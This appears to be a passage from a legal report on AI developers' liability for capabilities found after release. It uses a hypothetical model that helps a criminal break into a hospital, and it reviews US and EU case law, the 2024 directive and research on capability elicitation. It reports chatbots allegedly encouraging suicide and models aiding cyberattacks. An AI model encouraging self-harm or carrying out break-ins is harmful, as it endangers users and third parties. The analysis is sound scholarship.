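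Gabriel Weil, another law professor, favours strict liability because negligence seems not to cover any harm from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. In such a case, Weil argues, no court can name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless if a substantial risk remains. Ramakrishnan draws on *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case about a cricket ground, in which Lord Reid said that if cricket can't be played somewhere without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there. Ramakrishnan also cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

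Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health.

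The reply to Weil works well against a developer that knows it is releasing something with a large, poorly understood risk, but less well against one that has tested widely and found nothing alarming. The claimant would have to show that the risk was substantial on the evidence available at release, and a later discovery doesn't prove that by itself. Ramakrishnan accepts that developers often struggle to elicit everything a model can do before release, and that the most effective methods may become evident only afterwards. A careful developer would therefore allow for some error in its own scores, which Marlow did not do when it called the risk low.

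How much testing is enough depends on what is at stake. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer facing a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A basic $10 million safety programme would reduce the chance to 1%, an advanced $50 million one to 0.5%, and a comprehensive $200 million one to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan uses these figures to discuss insolvency, but they also show how demanding reasonable care can be. The advanced programme costs $40 million more than the basic one and lowers the expected loss by a further $1 billion (0.5% of $200 billion). The comprehensive programme costs another $150 million and lowers the expected loss by another $800 million. On these numbers, a developer that stopped at the advanced programme would have been careless, even if none of its rivals had done more.

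Nobody knows the probabilities this exactly, especially before testing. Still, the example suggests that no fixed budget or list of tests could define reasonable care for every model. Testing that would be exceptional for a model that writes advertisements may be the minimum a court would expect for one that might be able to shut down hospitals.

Ramakrishnan wants the jury to consider directly how much and what kind of safety testing the developer did. In a product liability case, the jury would more often hear about the product's design and whether a safer alternative was feasible. Focusing on design suits a boiler better than a model, because training finds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) by trial and error rather than by an engineer's choice. A developer might also be careless in monitoring users or deciding who gets access, even if nothing is wrong with the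 design.

Even if the hospital proved that Marlow had tested too little, it would still have to prove that this caused the attack. It would have to show that a better test would have revealed the skill, that Marlow would have acted on the result, and that this action would have stopped the criminal. The outside researchers' success is good evidence for the first point, but the other two are harder to prove. In *Vassallo*, the Massachusetts court accepted that failure to test is not a separate ground of liability, and cited an earlier ruling that such a failure is irrelevant unless the test would have produced useful information.

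Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible about causation, as they have been in other fields. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. On this reasoning, proof that Marlow had skimped on hacking tests could give the hospital much of what it needs to show causation.

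Ramakrishnan would go further when a model "malfunctions", for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The jury could then infer that the developer was careless without any other evidence, or the developer might have to prove that it was not careless. This rule would presume carelessness rather than knowledge, and a developer could answer it with evidence of careful testing. Marlow's case is an awkward fit because the model did what its user asked. One of Ramakrishnan's suggested definitions of a malfunction covers conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, which might include the break-in, but the proposal is mainly for models that go wrong by themselves.

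The hospital faces two further obstacles. Courts sometimes hold that a company has no duty to protect strangers from criminals who misuse its goods, although they are less likely to when the company carelessly let criminals get something highly dangerous. Negligence law also compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, so a patient physically harmed because doctors couldn't read the records would have a stronger claim than the hospital would for its lost income.

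### The rise and retreat of the hindsight test

The asbestos litigation also produced a much stricter rule. In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit described an unreasonably dangerous product as one that a reasonable person would not sell "if he knew the risk involved". It cited the law professors John Wade and W. Page Keeton, who had developed this test in the 1960s. Under this test, the court assumes that the seller knew of the danger and considers whether a reasonable seller with that knowledge would have sold the product, so the claimant doesn't have to prove what the seller knew or should have known.

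Under the hindsight test, the court assumes that the seller knew everything known by the time of the trial, even if scientists discovered it long after the sale. The court in Borel's case did not go that far, because it limited the duty to warn to discoverable dangers. A court applying the hindsight test to Marlow would assume that it knew on release day that its model could manage thirty-one of the fifty break-ins. The court would then ask whether a reasonable developer with that knowledge would have released the model in that form. Marlow couldn't argue that the skill had been hard to find, but it might still win, perhaps by showing that the same skill helped many more defenders to repair their systems.

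New Jersey's Supreme Court took the test furthest. According to ELR's summary, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982), asbestos companies wanted to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger when they made their products, but the court refused to let them. It held that strict liability does not depend on blame, so courts should treat a maker as knowing of the danger even if science could not have revealed it at the time.

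The court gave three reasons. Manufacturers can insure against losses and spread the cost through their prices, which injured workers can't do. Liability also encourages research, because what an industry knows depends partly on how much it spends on finding out. And trials about what scientists "could have" known would be long, expensive and confusing, since experts would have to speculate about what research nobody had paid for would have found.

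The third reason seems to apply strongly to AI, where the parties might argue endlessly about which prompts, tools and budgets a developer should have tried. But if the developer has kept a copy of its model, experts can test it with the methods known when it was released and see whether they reveal the capability. In this respect a court would have an easier task than it had with asbestos, since nobody can go back to 1940 and run a study on insulation workers. The experts would need to avoid using what they had learned since the release, but they could test much of what was in dispute.

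New Jersey retreated within two years, in its Supreme Court's *Feldman v Lederle* (1984), which concerned an antibiotic, Declomycin, that discoloured children's teeth. ELR reports that doctors began complaining to the manufacturer in mid-1963, and that the company had added a warning by the end of the year. A jury found for the company. After *Beshada*, the Supreme Court told the appeal court to reconsider, and the appeal court again decided for the company, reasoning that prescription drugs are a special category.

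The Supreme Court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held more generally that a manufacturer's duty to warn depends on what it knew, or should have known, from the information available when it distributed the product. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably available, because a manufacturer is better placed than an injured person to show what people in its field knew at the time.

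This reversed burden amounts to a rebuttable presumption of knowledge, similar to the one the Supreme Court of Canada applied to sellers in *ABB v. Domtar*. Marlow would win if it could show that no method available at release would have exposed the skill.

The New Jersey Supreme Court never overruled *Beshada*, and a much later New Jersey opinion still describes it as allowing liability for undiscoverable dangers. But the court limited its reach in *Becker v. Baron Bros* (1994), reversing a ruling, based on *Beshada*, that every asbestos product sold without a warning is defective as a matter of law.

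In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court declined to judge manufacturers by hindsight. The claimant was a shipyard electrician who had worked near people removing and installing asbestos insulation. The companies said that even scientists "at the vanguard" could not have known the danger at the exposure levels involved, but the trial judge excluded their evidence on this point. According to Casebriefs, the companies argued that liability without knowledge would be absolute, while the electrician argued that requiring knowledge would bring negligence back into strict liability.

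The Supreme Court held that the companies could present their evidence. It reasoned that strict liability was never meant to make manufacturers the insurers of everything they sell, and that companies might avoid developing new products if they had to pay for unknowable dangers. The court was also concerned about insurance. A later California decision, quoted by Ramakrishnan, doubts that manufacturers could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards," a phrase it takes from *Anderson*.

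The court answered the electrician's objection by keeping one difference between strict liability and negligence. A manufacturer could defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it reasonably judged a risk too small to mention. That is no defence to strict liability if the risk was known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge then available. This could matter when a test reveals a worrying skill that an AI developer sincerely judges to be minor.

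Massachusetts came closest to the rule this report considers. Under *Hayes v. Ariens* (1984), whose wording vLex reproduces, courts presumed that a vendor was fully informed of all risks at the time of sale and compared its warning with the one a prudent vendor with that knowledge would have given. The *Hayes* court relied partly on *Beshada*, which New Jersey began to abandon that same year. The presumption lasted until *Vassallo v. Baxter* (1998), a case about leaking breast implants.

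The Massachusetts court gave up the hindsight rule mainly because it thought the law should encourage conduct that people are capable of, and nobody can warn of an unknowable risk. It also noted that Massachusetts was by then one of only four states listed as using hindsight, with Hawaii, Pennsylvania and Washington, and that Colorado, New Jersey and Louisiana had changed their rules. Many scholars, including Wade himself in a 1983 article, opposed liability for unknowable risks. The change did not help the implant makers, because the jury had already found them negligent.

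The argument about conduct is decisive if the law aims only to improve warnings. It is less decisive if the law also aims to encourage research, which manufacturers can do, and the Massachusetts court did not discuss *Beshada*'s point about research. Whether such liability would lead AI developers to test more is a separate question. At least as a statement about knowledge, the old presumption was a fiction, and the court was right to replace it with a standard that a manufacturer could meet.

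Even when a standard is based on foreseeable risk, people can dispute how specific the maker's foresight must be. The law firm Nutter describes a Massachusetts town's claim against Monsanto over PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, in building caulk. The town argued that it only had to show that people could have foreseen a risk of PCBs evaporating from the caulk in 1969. The federal appeals court disagreed and found for Monsanto. In its view, nobody could reasonably have foreseen a risk that PCBs would escape in amounts dangerous enough to require a clean-up.

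Marlow could make a similar argument. It had seen its model succeed at 8% of the tasks, so it knew the model had some skill, but not that the success rate could reach 62%. Under the approach in the Monsanto case, the hospital would have to show that the more dangerous level of skill was foreseeable. It probably could, because the researchers used well-known techniques that often raise scores.

### Europe's development-risk defence

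The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 1985 (85/374/EEC) makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defective product, whether or not the producer was careless. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Under the development-risk defence in article 7(e), the producer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation. Unlike a claimant in an American negligence case, the injured person does not have to show what the producer should have done.

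The defence was a political compromise, and article 15 let each country leave it out of its law. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. An injured person can therefore recover damages in Finland for a defect that nobody could have discovered, while the producer might avoid liability for the same defect in Germany or Italy.

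In case C-300/95, *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a British law under which liability could depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered the defect. The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability back into negligence by letting producers rely on what was normal in their industry. The court agreed with much of the Commission's reading. It held that producers are presumed to have been informed of the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, regardless of the usual practice in their industry.

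The court counted only knowledge that was accessible when the product went into circulation. Its Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, had said it would be unrealistic to expect a European producer to know of work that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal that never left the region. But he also thought that a single accessible opinion warning of a danger could defeat the defence, even if most scientists disagreed. Britain won the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law in a way that conflicted with the directive.

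A developer is presumed to know the elicitation methods in public papers and code repositories, however obscure. A method that a rival laboratory keeps secret is probably not accessible. The cost of using a method seems not to matter, since article 7(e) concerns only whether existing knowledge made discovery possible. If Marlow could have found the skill only by spending a year and a great deal of money on published techniques, a court applying negligence might excuse Marlow, but the European defence would probably fail.

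The 1985 directive may not cover software. It defines products as movable things, plus electricity, and lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether a computer program on its own qualifies.

### The new European directive

Directive 2024/2853 expressly makes software a product, and its recitals include AI systems, whether the customer runs them on a device or uses them over the internet. It does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

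Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), certain damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The hospital therefore could not sue, but a patient harmed by the loss of the records could. The criminal's part in the attack would not reduce what Marlow owed the patient, because a producer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.

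The development-risk defence survives in a narrower form. Under article 11, the maker must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not enough for anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market, or during the period when the product was within the maker's control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else. A boiler maker usually loses control on delivery, but a developer that runs its model on its own computers keeps control after release because it can change the model every day.

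This could decide a case like Marlow's. Suppose the researchers invented their method five weeks after release, and the criminal used it once they had published it. Under the 1985 directive, the defence would depend only on what could be known on the day of release, and Marlow would win. The new directive is most naturally read as ending that protection, at least for later attacks, once the method became public, because Marlow still controlled the model then. The text gives no grace period, so courts will have to decide whether a developer is liable for an attack on the day after publication, before anyone could have fixed the model.

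The position is less clear for a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. It can offer a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. If courts decide that the developer no longer controls the model, it keeps its defence against later discoveries, although it chose the form of release that made correction hardest. If they decide that being able to offer updates counts as control, it could be liable for copies it can't correct.

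Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause was within the maker's control. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after release.

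The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. Once the court finds a defect, it must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

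A broader presumption covers technically complex cases. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The recitals cite machine learning as an example of such complexity. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

None of them is a presumption of knowledge, because the claimant does not have to prove what the maker knew. But they serve much of the same purpose. The strongest argument for presuming knowledge was that the developer holds the test logs and internal messages. Under the directive, a developer that withholds this evidence risks a finding that its model was defective, but if it produces the evidence, it can still use it in its defence.

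Countries can still depart from the development-risk defence under article 18. A country that already excludes the defence may keep its rule if it notifies the Commission. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate. The country must first send its proposal to the Commission, which may give a non-binding opinion. A country could therefore try to exclude the defence for certain AI systems, but not for all products.

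The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that excludes software. France implemented the 1985 directive in 1998, ten years late.

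### Marlow's case in three versions

Varying the facts of Marlow's case makes the differences between these rules clearer. In the first version, the original, ordinary testing would have found the skill. In the second, the methods were public, but finding the skill would have taken a year of specialist work on a scale that no developer had attempted. In the third, researchers invented the necessary method after the release. The criminal always strikes after the researchers have published their method.

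The table assumes that the skill counts as a defect where the rule requires one, that each law covers AI models, and that the claimant can prove causation. The claimant is an injured patient in all but the last two rows. Under the rules on warnings, the patient would also have to show that a warning could have prevented the injury.

| Rule | Ordinary testing would have found the skill | Only exceptional effort would have | No method then known would have |
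|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably liable | Not liable, unless the danger was grave enough to justify the effort | Not liable for missing the skill, but possibly for releasing a model with a large known uncertainty or for reacting slowly to the discovery |
| Duty to warn in Massachusetts since 1998 | Liable | Liable only if reasonable testing would have included such effort | Not liable for silence at release, but must warn at least its customers after the discovery |
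| Duty to warn in New Jersey since 1984 | Liable | Liable unless Marlow proves that the information was not reasonably available | Not liable for silence at release if Marlow proves the same |
| Duty to warn in California since 1991 | Liable | Possibly liable, because the risk was knowable | Not liable for silence at release |
| Hindsight test | Liable if a reasonable developer that knew of the skill would not have released the model in that form | Same | Same |
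| 1985 directive, with the defence | Liable | Probably liable, because cost is no excuse | Not liable if Marlow proves that discovery was impossible at release |
| 2024 directive, with the defence | Liable | Probably liable | Probably liable if Marlow still controlled the model after publication; otherwise not |
| Either directive, in a country that excludes the defence | Liable | Liable | Liable |
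| Sales law in France and Louisiana (customers only) | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Sales law in Quebec (customers only) | Liable | Probably liable | Possibly not liable, if the courts accept a development-risk defence |

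## Whether an unelicited capability is a defect present at release

Every entry in that table assumes that the model's skill at breaking into computers was a defect, and most assume that the model already had it on release day. Marlow's model was unchanged five weeks later, which suggests that it had the skill at release. But the outside researchers had added a command line, a memory and nineteen more attempts per task, so the hospital would have to show that the skill came from the model rather than from these additions. It would also have to explain why a skill that many customers value is a defect.

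### Eliciting a capability and creating one

Researchers have a similar dispute about post-training, the further training a language model gets after learning from a huge body of text. Models often perform much better afterwards, but it is hard to tell whether post-training taught them something new or brought out what they could already do. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) base the distinction on the set of behaviours a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more reliable, while creation adds new ones to it.

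Some post-training rewards good answers but penalises the model for straying far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model solves a practice break-in once in a thousand attempts and fails in one particular way half the time. If the success earns one point more than the failure and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds between them by e^10, or about 22,000. The success goes from 500 times less likely than the failure to about 44 times more likely, but the model could already do the task before training. If its original probability of success had been zero, no reward could have raised it.

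In practice, nobody can tell which outputs have zero probability. Language models give at least a tiny probability to a vast number of word sequences, which is why Li and Liu define the set by what a limited budget can reach. They accept that there is no single way to measure it, and that the result depends on the original model, how testers sample its answers, how they judge success and how much computation they have available. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, notes that a limited number of samples can't distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes twenty attempts has a 98% chance of seeing only failures.

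Qu also describes a middle case, in which a model has all the component skills but can't combine them. It might be able to scan a network, spot an outdated program and write code that exploits it, but not do all three in order. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions performed every component reliably but did not improve under reward-based training, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After modest training on combined tasks, reward-based training brought large gains. In an earlier experiment that Qu discusses, however, models that had learned two functions separately learned through rewards to apply one to the other's result. Evidence that Marlow's model had the component skills on release day would therefore not prove that it could carry out a whole break-in.

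A court has an advantage over a tester because, by the time of a trial, somebody has already made the model do the harmful thing with an effort they were willing to make. Eliciting the capability was therefore evidently practical by then. The court still has to decide where the skill came from. It could fairly call the capability latent if the released model already had the skill and the later method only brought it out.

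Whether anyone could have known of the method at release is a question for the development-risk defence, which the maker has to prove. The court should not ask it when deciding whether there was a defect, because treating an undiscoverable capability as absent would shift the burden of proof to the injured person.

### Five ways a capability can appear after release

If a model shows a new capability when nothing but the prompt has changed, it almost always had that capability at release. A model that breaks into a system after a clearer instruction already had the skill to do so, just as a tractor whose brakes fail on a steep hill already had faulty brakes on level ground. The exception is when the prompt itself supplies the skill. If a user pastes in a working attack program and asks the model to run it, the model has shown only that it can follow directions.

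A new scaffold is a harder case. Li and Liu say that some gains from tools and search create a capability, because a tool can bring in information the model lacks and a search can keep half-finished attempts the model would otherwise lose. Marlow's lawyers could use this to argue that the researchers created the skill after release. But Li and Liu are explaining what training does to a model, and the researchers did no training. A plain command line also contains no knowledge of how to attack a network.

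An expert could test the argument by running the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If the weaker model also solved about thirty of the fifty tasks, the scaffold probably supplied most of the skill. If it solved only three, most of the skill probably came from Marlow's model, and a court could call the capability latent. Some results will fall in between, because some scaffolds contain expert attack plans that only a strong model can carry out.

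The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires a court assessing a product to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A common scaffold seems to be such a product. Under the directive's recitals, a maker doesn't consent to someone else's component merely by making the connection technically possible. Marlow would therefore not control an outsider's scaffold, but a court could still consider the scaffold's foreseeable effects.

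More computation per task can mean more attempts. Li and Liu say that behaviour is in a model's "tail" if it is rare on a single attempt but appears under a larger sampling budget. They count training that makes such behaviour common as elicitation. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts on average, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. This method suits break-ins because an attacker can see immediately which attempt worked. A court could call such a capability latent even if nobody could afford a thousand attempts on release day, though the expense would matter in deciding whether Marlow should have found it.

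Repeated attempts can also produce success without skill. Qu warns that a large sampling budget can yield correct answers by chance when there are few possible answers. For example, a model can open a four-digit lock by trying all ten thousand combinations. Before calling a skill latent, a court should therefore ask whether the model did better than blind guessing.

Fine-tuning by a third party changes a model's weights, so the harmful model is no longer the one Marlow released. The new training may have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Li and Liu explain that demonstrations from a richer source can pass on behaviour the model would not have produced on its own. An expert could check whether the original model ever succeeds in many attempts and how much training the change required. If two hundred short examples made Marlow's model an expert attacker but did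 little for a comparable model, most of the skill was probably latent. If the training used a million detailed records of attacks, the court should not attribute the skill to the released model without other evidence.

Under the European directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. A criminal who fine-tunes a model for private use would not qualify, so the injured person might have only the original developer to sue. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change and the change raises the risk or alters the hazard. This could discourage frank risk assessments, because a developer that predicts dangerous fine-tuning may find it harder to argue that the fine-tuner became the manufacturer. A bill proposed by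 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, also includes a clause on "substantial alteration".

When the developer itself updates a model, whether a capability was present at release depends on what the update changed. If the update replaced the weights and the new version can break into systems that the old one never could, the skill was not latent in the original, but it may have been latent in the new version since its release. If the update only gave the model access to a command line or removed a filter, the original may have had the skill all along. The developer is responsible for the change in both cases, and an expert can compare the two versions if the developer has kept them.

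When a capability arose matters less in Europe if the developer keeps control of the model. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, argues that a court should judge a changing product by its condition when it left the maker's control, not only when it reached the market. If the developer still controlled the model when the harm occurred, the injured person would not need to prove that the model had the capability at its original release.

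### Downloadable models

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall them. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, connect it to any scaffold and train it further where the developer can't observe it. The developer should therefore expect a wider range of uses than for a model it runs on its own computers, where it can decide whether to offer fine-tuning. A skill that cheap, familiar fine-tuning brings out of a downloaded model is a strong candidate for a latent capability, but one that requires a costly new training programme is not, even if the licence permits such training.

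Publishing the weights makes the evidence easier to obtain. The hospital's experts could download the original files and test exactly what Marlow had released. If the model had stayed on Marlow's computers, Marlow might have been the only one with the old version, and might have deleted it.

Publishing a model can also take it outside the European directive, which exempts non-commercial open-source software. The European Union explains in the directive's recitals that a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not. Giving a product away does not by itself qualify it for the exemption, because a free product can still form part of a business. A developer that publishes weights to attract paying customers would have trouble claiming the exemption, while a university group that shares a model for research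 would have a better case.

### The capability or the missing warning as the defect

Even if the skill was latent, it may not be a defect. In sales law, a latent defect must be serious enough that the buyer would not have bought at that price had they known about it. Suppose a security firm buys access to Marlow's model to test its clients' networks. The firm expects the model to break into four systems out of fifty and finds that it can break into thirty-one. The skill that harmed the hospital is valuable to the firm, which still gets everything it paid for and can now find many more weaknesses for its clients to repair.

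The European definition is easier for the hospital's patients to use. Under its recitals, defectiveness depends on the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than on fitness for use. A model could therefore satisfy all its buyers and still be defective. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, but the recitals' examples are children and machine operators who lose concentration. A criminal attack on a hospital is much more deliberate, and the text doesn't settle whether it counts as foreseeable misuse.

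Another recital makes a manufacturer liable for harm from unexpected behaviour if it designed the product with the ability to develop such behaviour. The passage concerns products that can learn or acquire new features after release, though its wording could also describe an unelicited capability. Izquierdo Grau applies it to generative AI on the basis that such systems keep learning from their surroundings. Marlow's model learned nothing after release, so the skill the researchers found was already there and can hardly be called a new feature.

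The defect could be the capability itself, the missing warning or the missing safeguard. If it is the capability, the obvious remedy is to make the model worse at computer security, which would also harm the people who defend networks. A court would also have to decide how much skill is too much, and it would have no basis for accepting a model that manages twenty break-ins but not one that manages thirty. The argument for treating a capability as a defect is stronger for skills that almost no honest customer would miss if the developer removed them, such as planning the production of a nerve agent.

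A presumption of knowledge also fits poorly here, because a developer is not to blame merely for knowing that its model has a skill. A developer may know that its model can carry out expert-level cyberattacks, give access only to vetted security firms and watch closely for misuse. If the capability were the defect, that developer would have knowingly supplied a defective product.

The missing warning is more closely connected to knowledge, which is why the old Massachusetts presumption applied to warnings. A warning might have helped a bank that was about to connect Marlow's model to its network, because the bank could have limited what the model could reach, but it would not have helped the hospital. In Europe, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so Marlow could not avoid liability by listing every crime its model might assist.

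### Missing safeguards and Garcia v. Character Technologies

Recent American lawsuits over chatbots concentrate on safeguards. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, Adam Raine's parents claim in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT's lack of effective content safeguards was a design defect. A California court has also coordinated a group of claims as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The National Law Review reports that the claimants allege inadequate safety testing, a lack of safety features and a "sycophantic design" (one that flatters users and agrees too readily). They object to how OpenAI built and protected ChatGPT, rather than to its ability to hold a conversation.

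*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) shows why claimants frame their cases this way. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot on the Character.AI app, modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, had encouraged him.

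The defendants asked the federal trial court in Florida to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service. The court started with the usual rule that ideas, words and images are not products. It then relied on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed the driver's app was distracting. The judge in that case had treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than the ideas it conveyed.

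Garcia complained about the app's content, including the sexual nature of some conversations and what the characters had said about suicide. She also complained about its design, alleging that it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. The court held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. In its view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

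In Marlow's case, this approach makes the missing safeguard a better candidate for a defect than the capability. The attack code the model wrote for the criminal consists of words, so a claim that the model should not have been able to write it looks like a complaint about content. Identity checks, a filter on break-in requests and monitoring for suspicious accounts are closer to the design features in *Garcia*.

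*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) appeared on the blog of the law professor Eric Goldman, who considers the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that design choices are themselves a form of expression, and that the US Constitution may prevent courts from requiring some of the remedies, such as age checks. His first point is correct, but it doesn't make the distinction useless. A court has to look at the attack code to decide whether a filter was necessary, but it can still hold that the defect was the lack of a filter.

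Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Garcia alleged that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of the underlying model. The court held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. It noted that a product liability claim does not require such knowledge. Goldman objects that the court could not yet consider anything the companies had done to correct the problem.

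*Garcia* is weak authority, because the court had to assume that the allegations were true. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield 2026) treats the ruling as part of a shift towards regarding software as a product, but notes that the court later refused to certify an appeal. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeal court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt (Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Whether chatbots are products remains open in California, where OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review.

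### Intended design and consumer expectations

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design and extends the idea to malfunctions. In July 2026, a law professor who works on the Institute's project on civil liability for AI described a problem with applying this definition to AI safeguards. The definition works for an airbag, which the maker intends to open under specified physical conditions. If the airbag does what the maker specified and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But an AI safeguard usually aims at an outcome, such as filtering harmful content, so every harmful answer that gets through departs from the design.

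Suppose Marlow installs a filter that stops 99% of requests for help with break-ins, while a rival installs none. Marlow would be strictly liable whenever the filter failed, but the rival would not be liable on the same ground, because its model had no intended safeguard to depart from. The professor calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures, and proposes returning to what the professor considers the original meaning of the Institute's earlier Restatement, under which a product malfunctions if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning don't expect a filter to stop everything.

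This is a better test for AI malfunctions because it removes the penalty for trying to prevent harm. It would also hold Marlow to its published statement that the risk was low, since customers would have based their expectations on it. But the hospital was not a consumer of the model and had no chance to read a warning. If a warning can lower the standard, a developer could protect itself by telling customers that its model might help criminals. The European test refers to the public at large, so it better suits people who aren't customers, and it still doesn't require a perfect filter.

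Neither test depends on what the maker knew. A presumption of knowledge matters more where the claimant must show carelessness, or where the maker can argue in its defense that it could not have known of the danger.

In those cases, the presumption is most coherent if the defect is a missing safeguard. Marlow knows which filters, identity checks and monitoring it installed, so the court would have to presume only that it also knew of the one skill that caused the harm and made stronger safeguards necessary. Marlow could try to rebut that presumption with its test records. Supplying a dangerous skill without adequate protection, while knowing of both the skill and the safeguards in place, is a recognisable fault. The presumption fits less well if Marlow installed a sensible safeguard and the criminal got past it, because the court would then also have to presume that Marlow knew of a flaw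 in the safeguard.

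## How far tests before release fall short

The easier Marlow could have found its model's hacking skill before release, the fairer it is to presume that Marlow knew of it. Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure how much skill ordinary testing misses, typically by testing a model with a simple method, retesting it with better ones and comparing the scores. The difference is a fraction of a percentage point on some tests, but on others a better method lets the model finish tasks seven times as long.

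### Early measurements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a search engine or asking it to reason step by step. The inventors of these techniques had tested them on different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need a larger amount, C′, to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

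Their example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion weights whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. GPT-3 took about twenty times as much computation to train, so on these tests the tools helped more than a twentyfold increase in training computation. Teaching Toolformer to use them took about 0.1% of the computation of its original training.

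Most of the techniques in the review improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Comparing a technique to extra training can also overstate its importance, because a calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas twenty times more training would probably improve almost everything the model does.

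METR (2024), an independent group that evaluates AI models, measured the effect directly on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple web service. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 with only its initial training succeeded at 5% of the tasks. After OpenAI's post-training, the June 2023 version succeeded at 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

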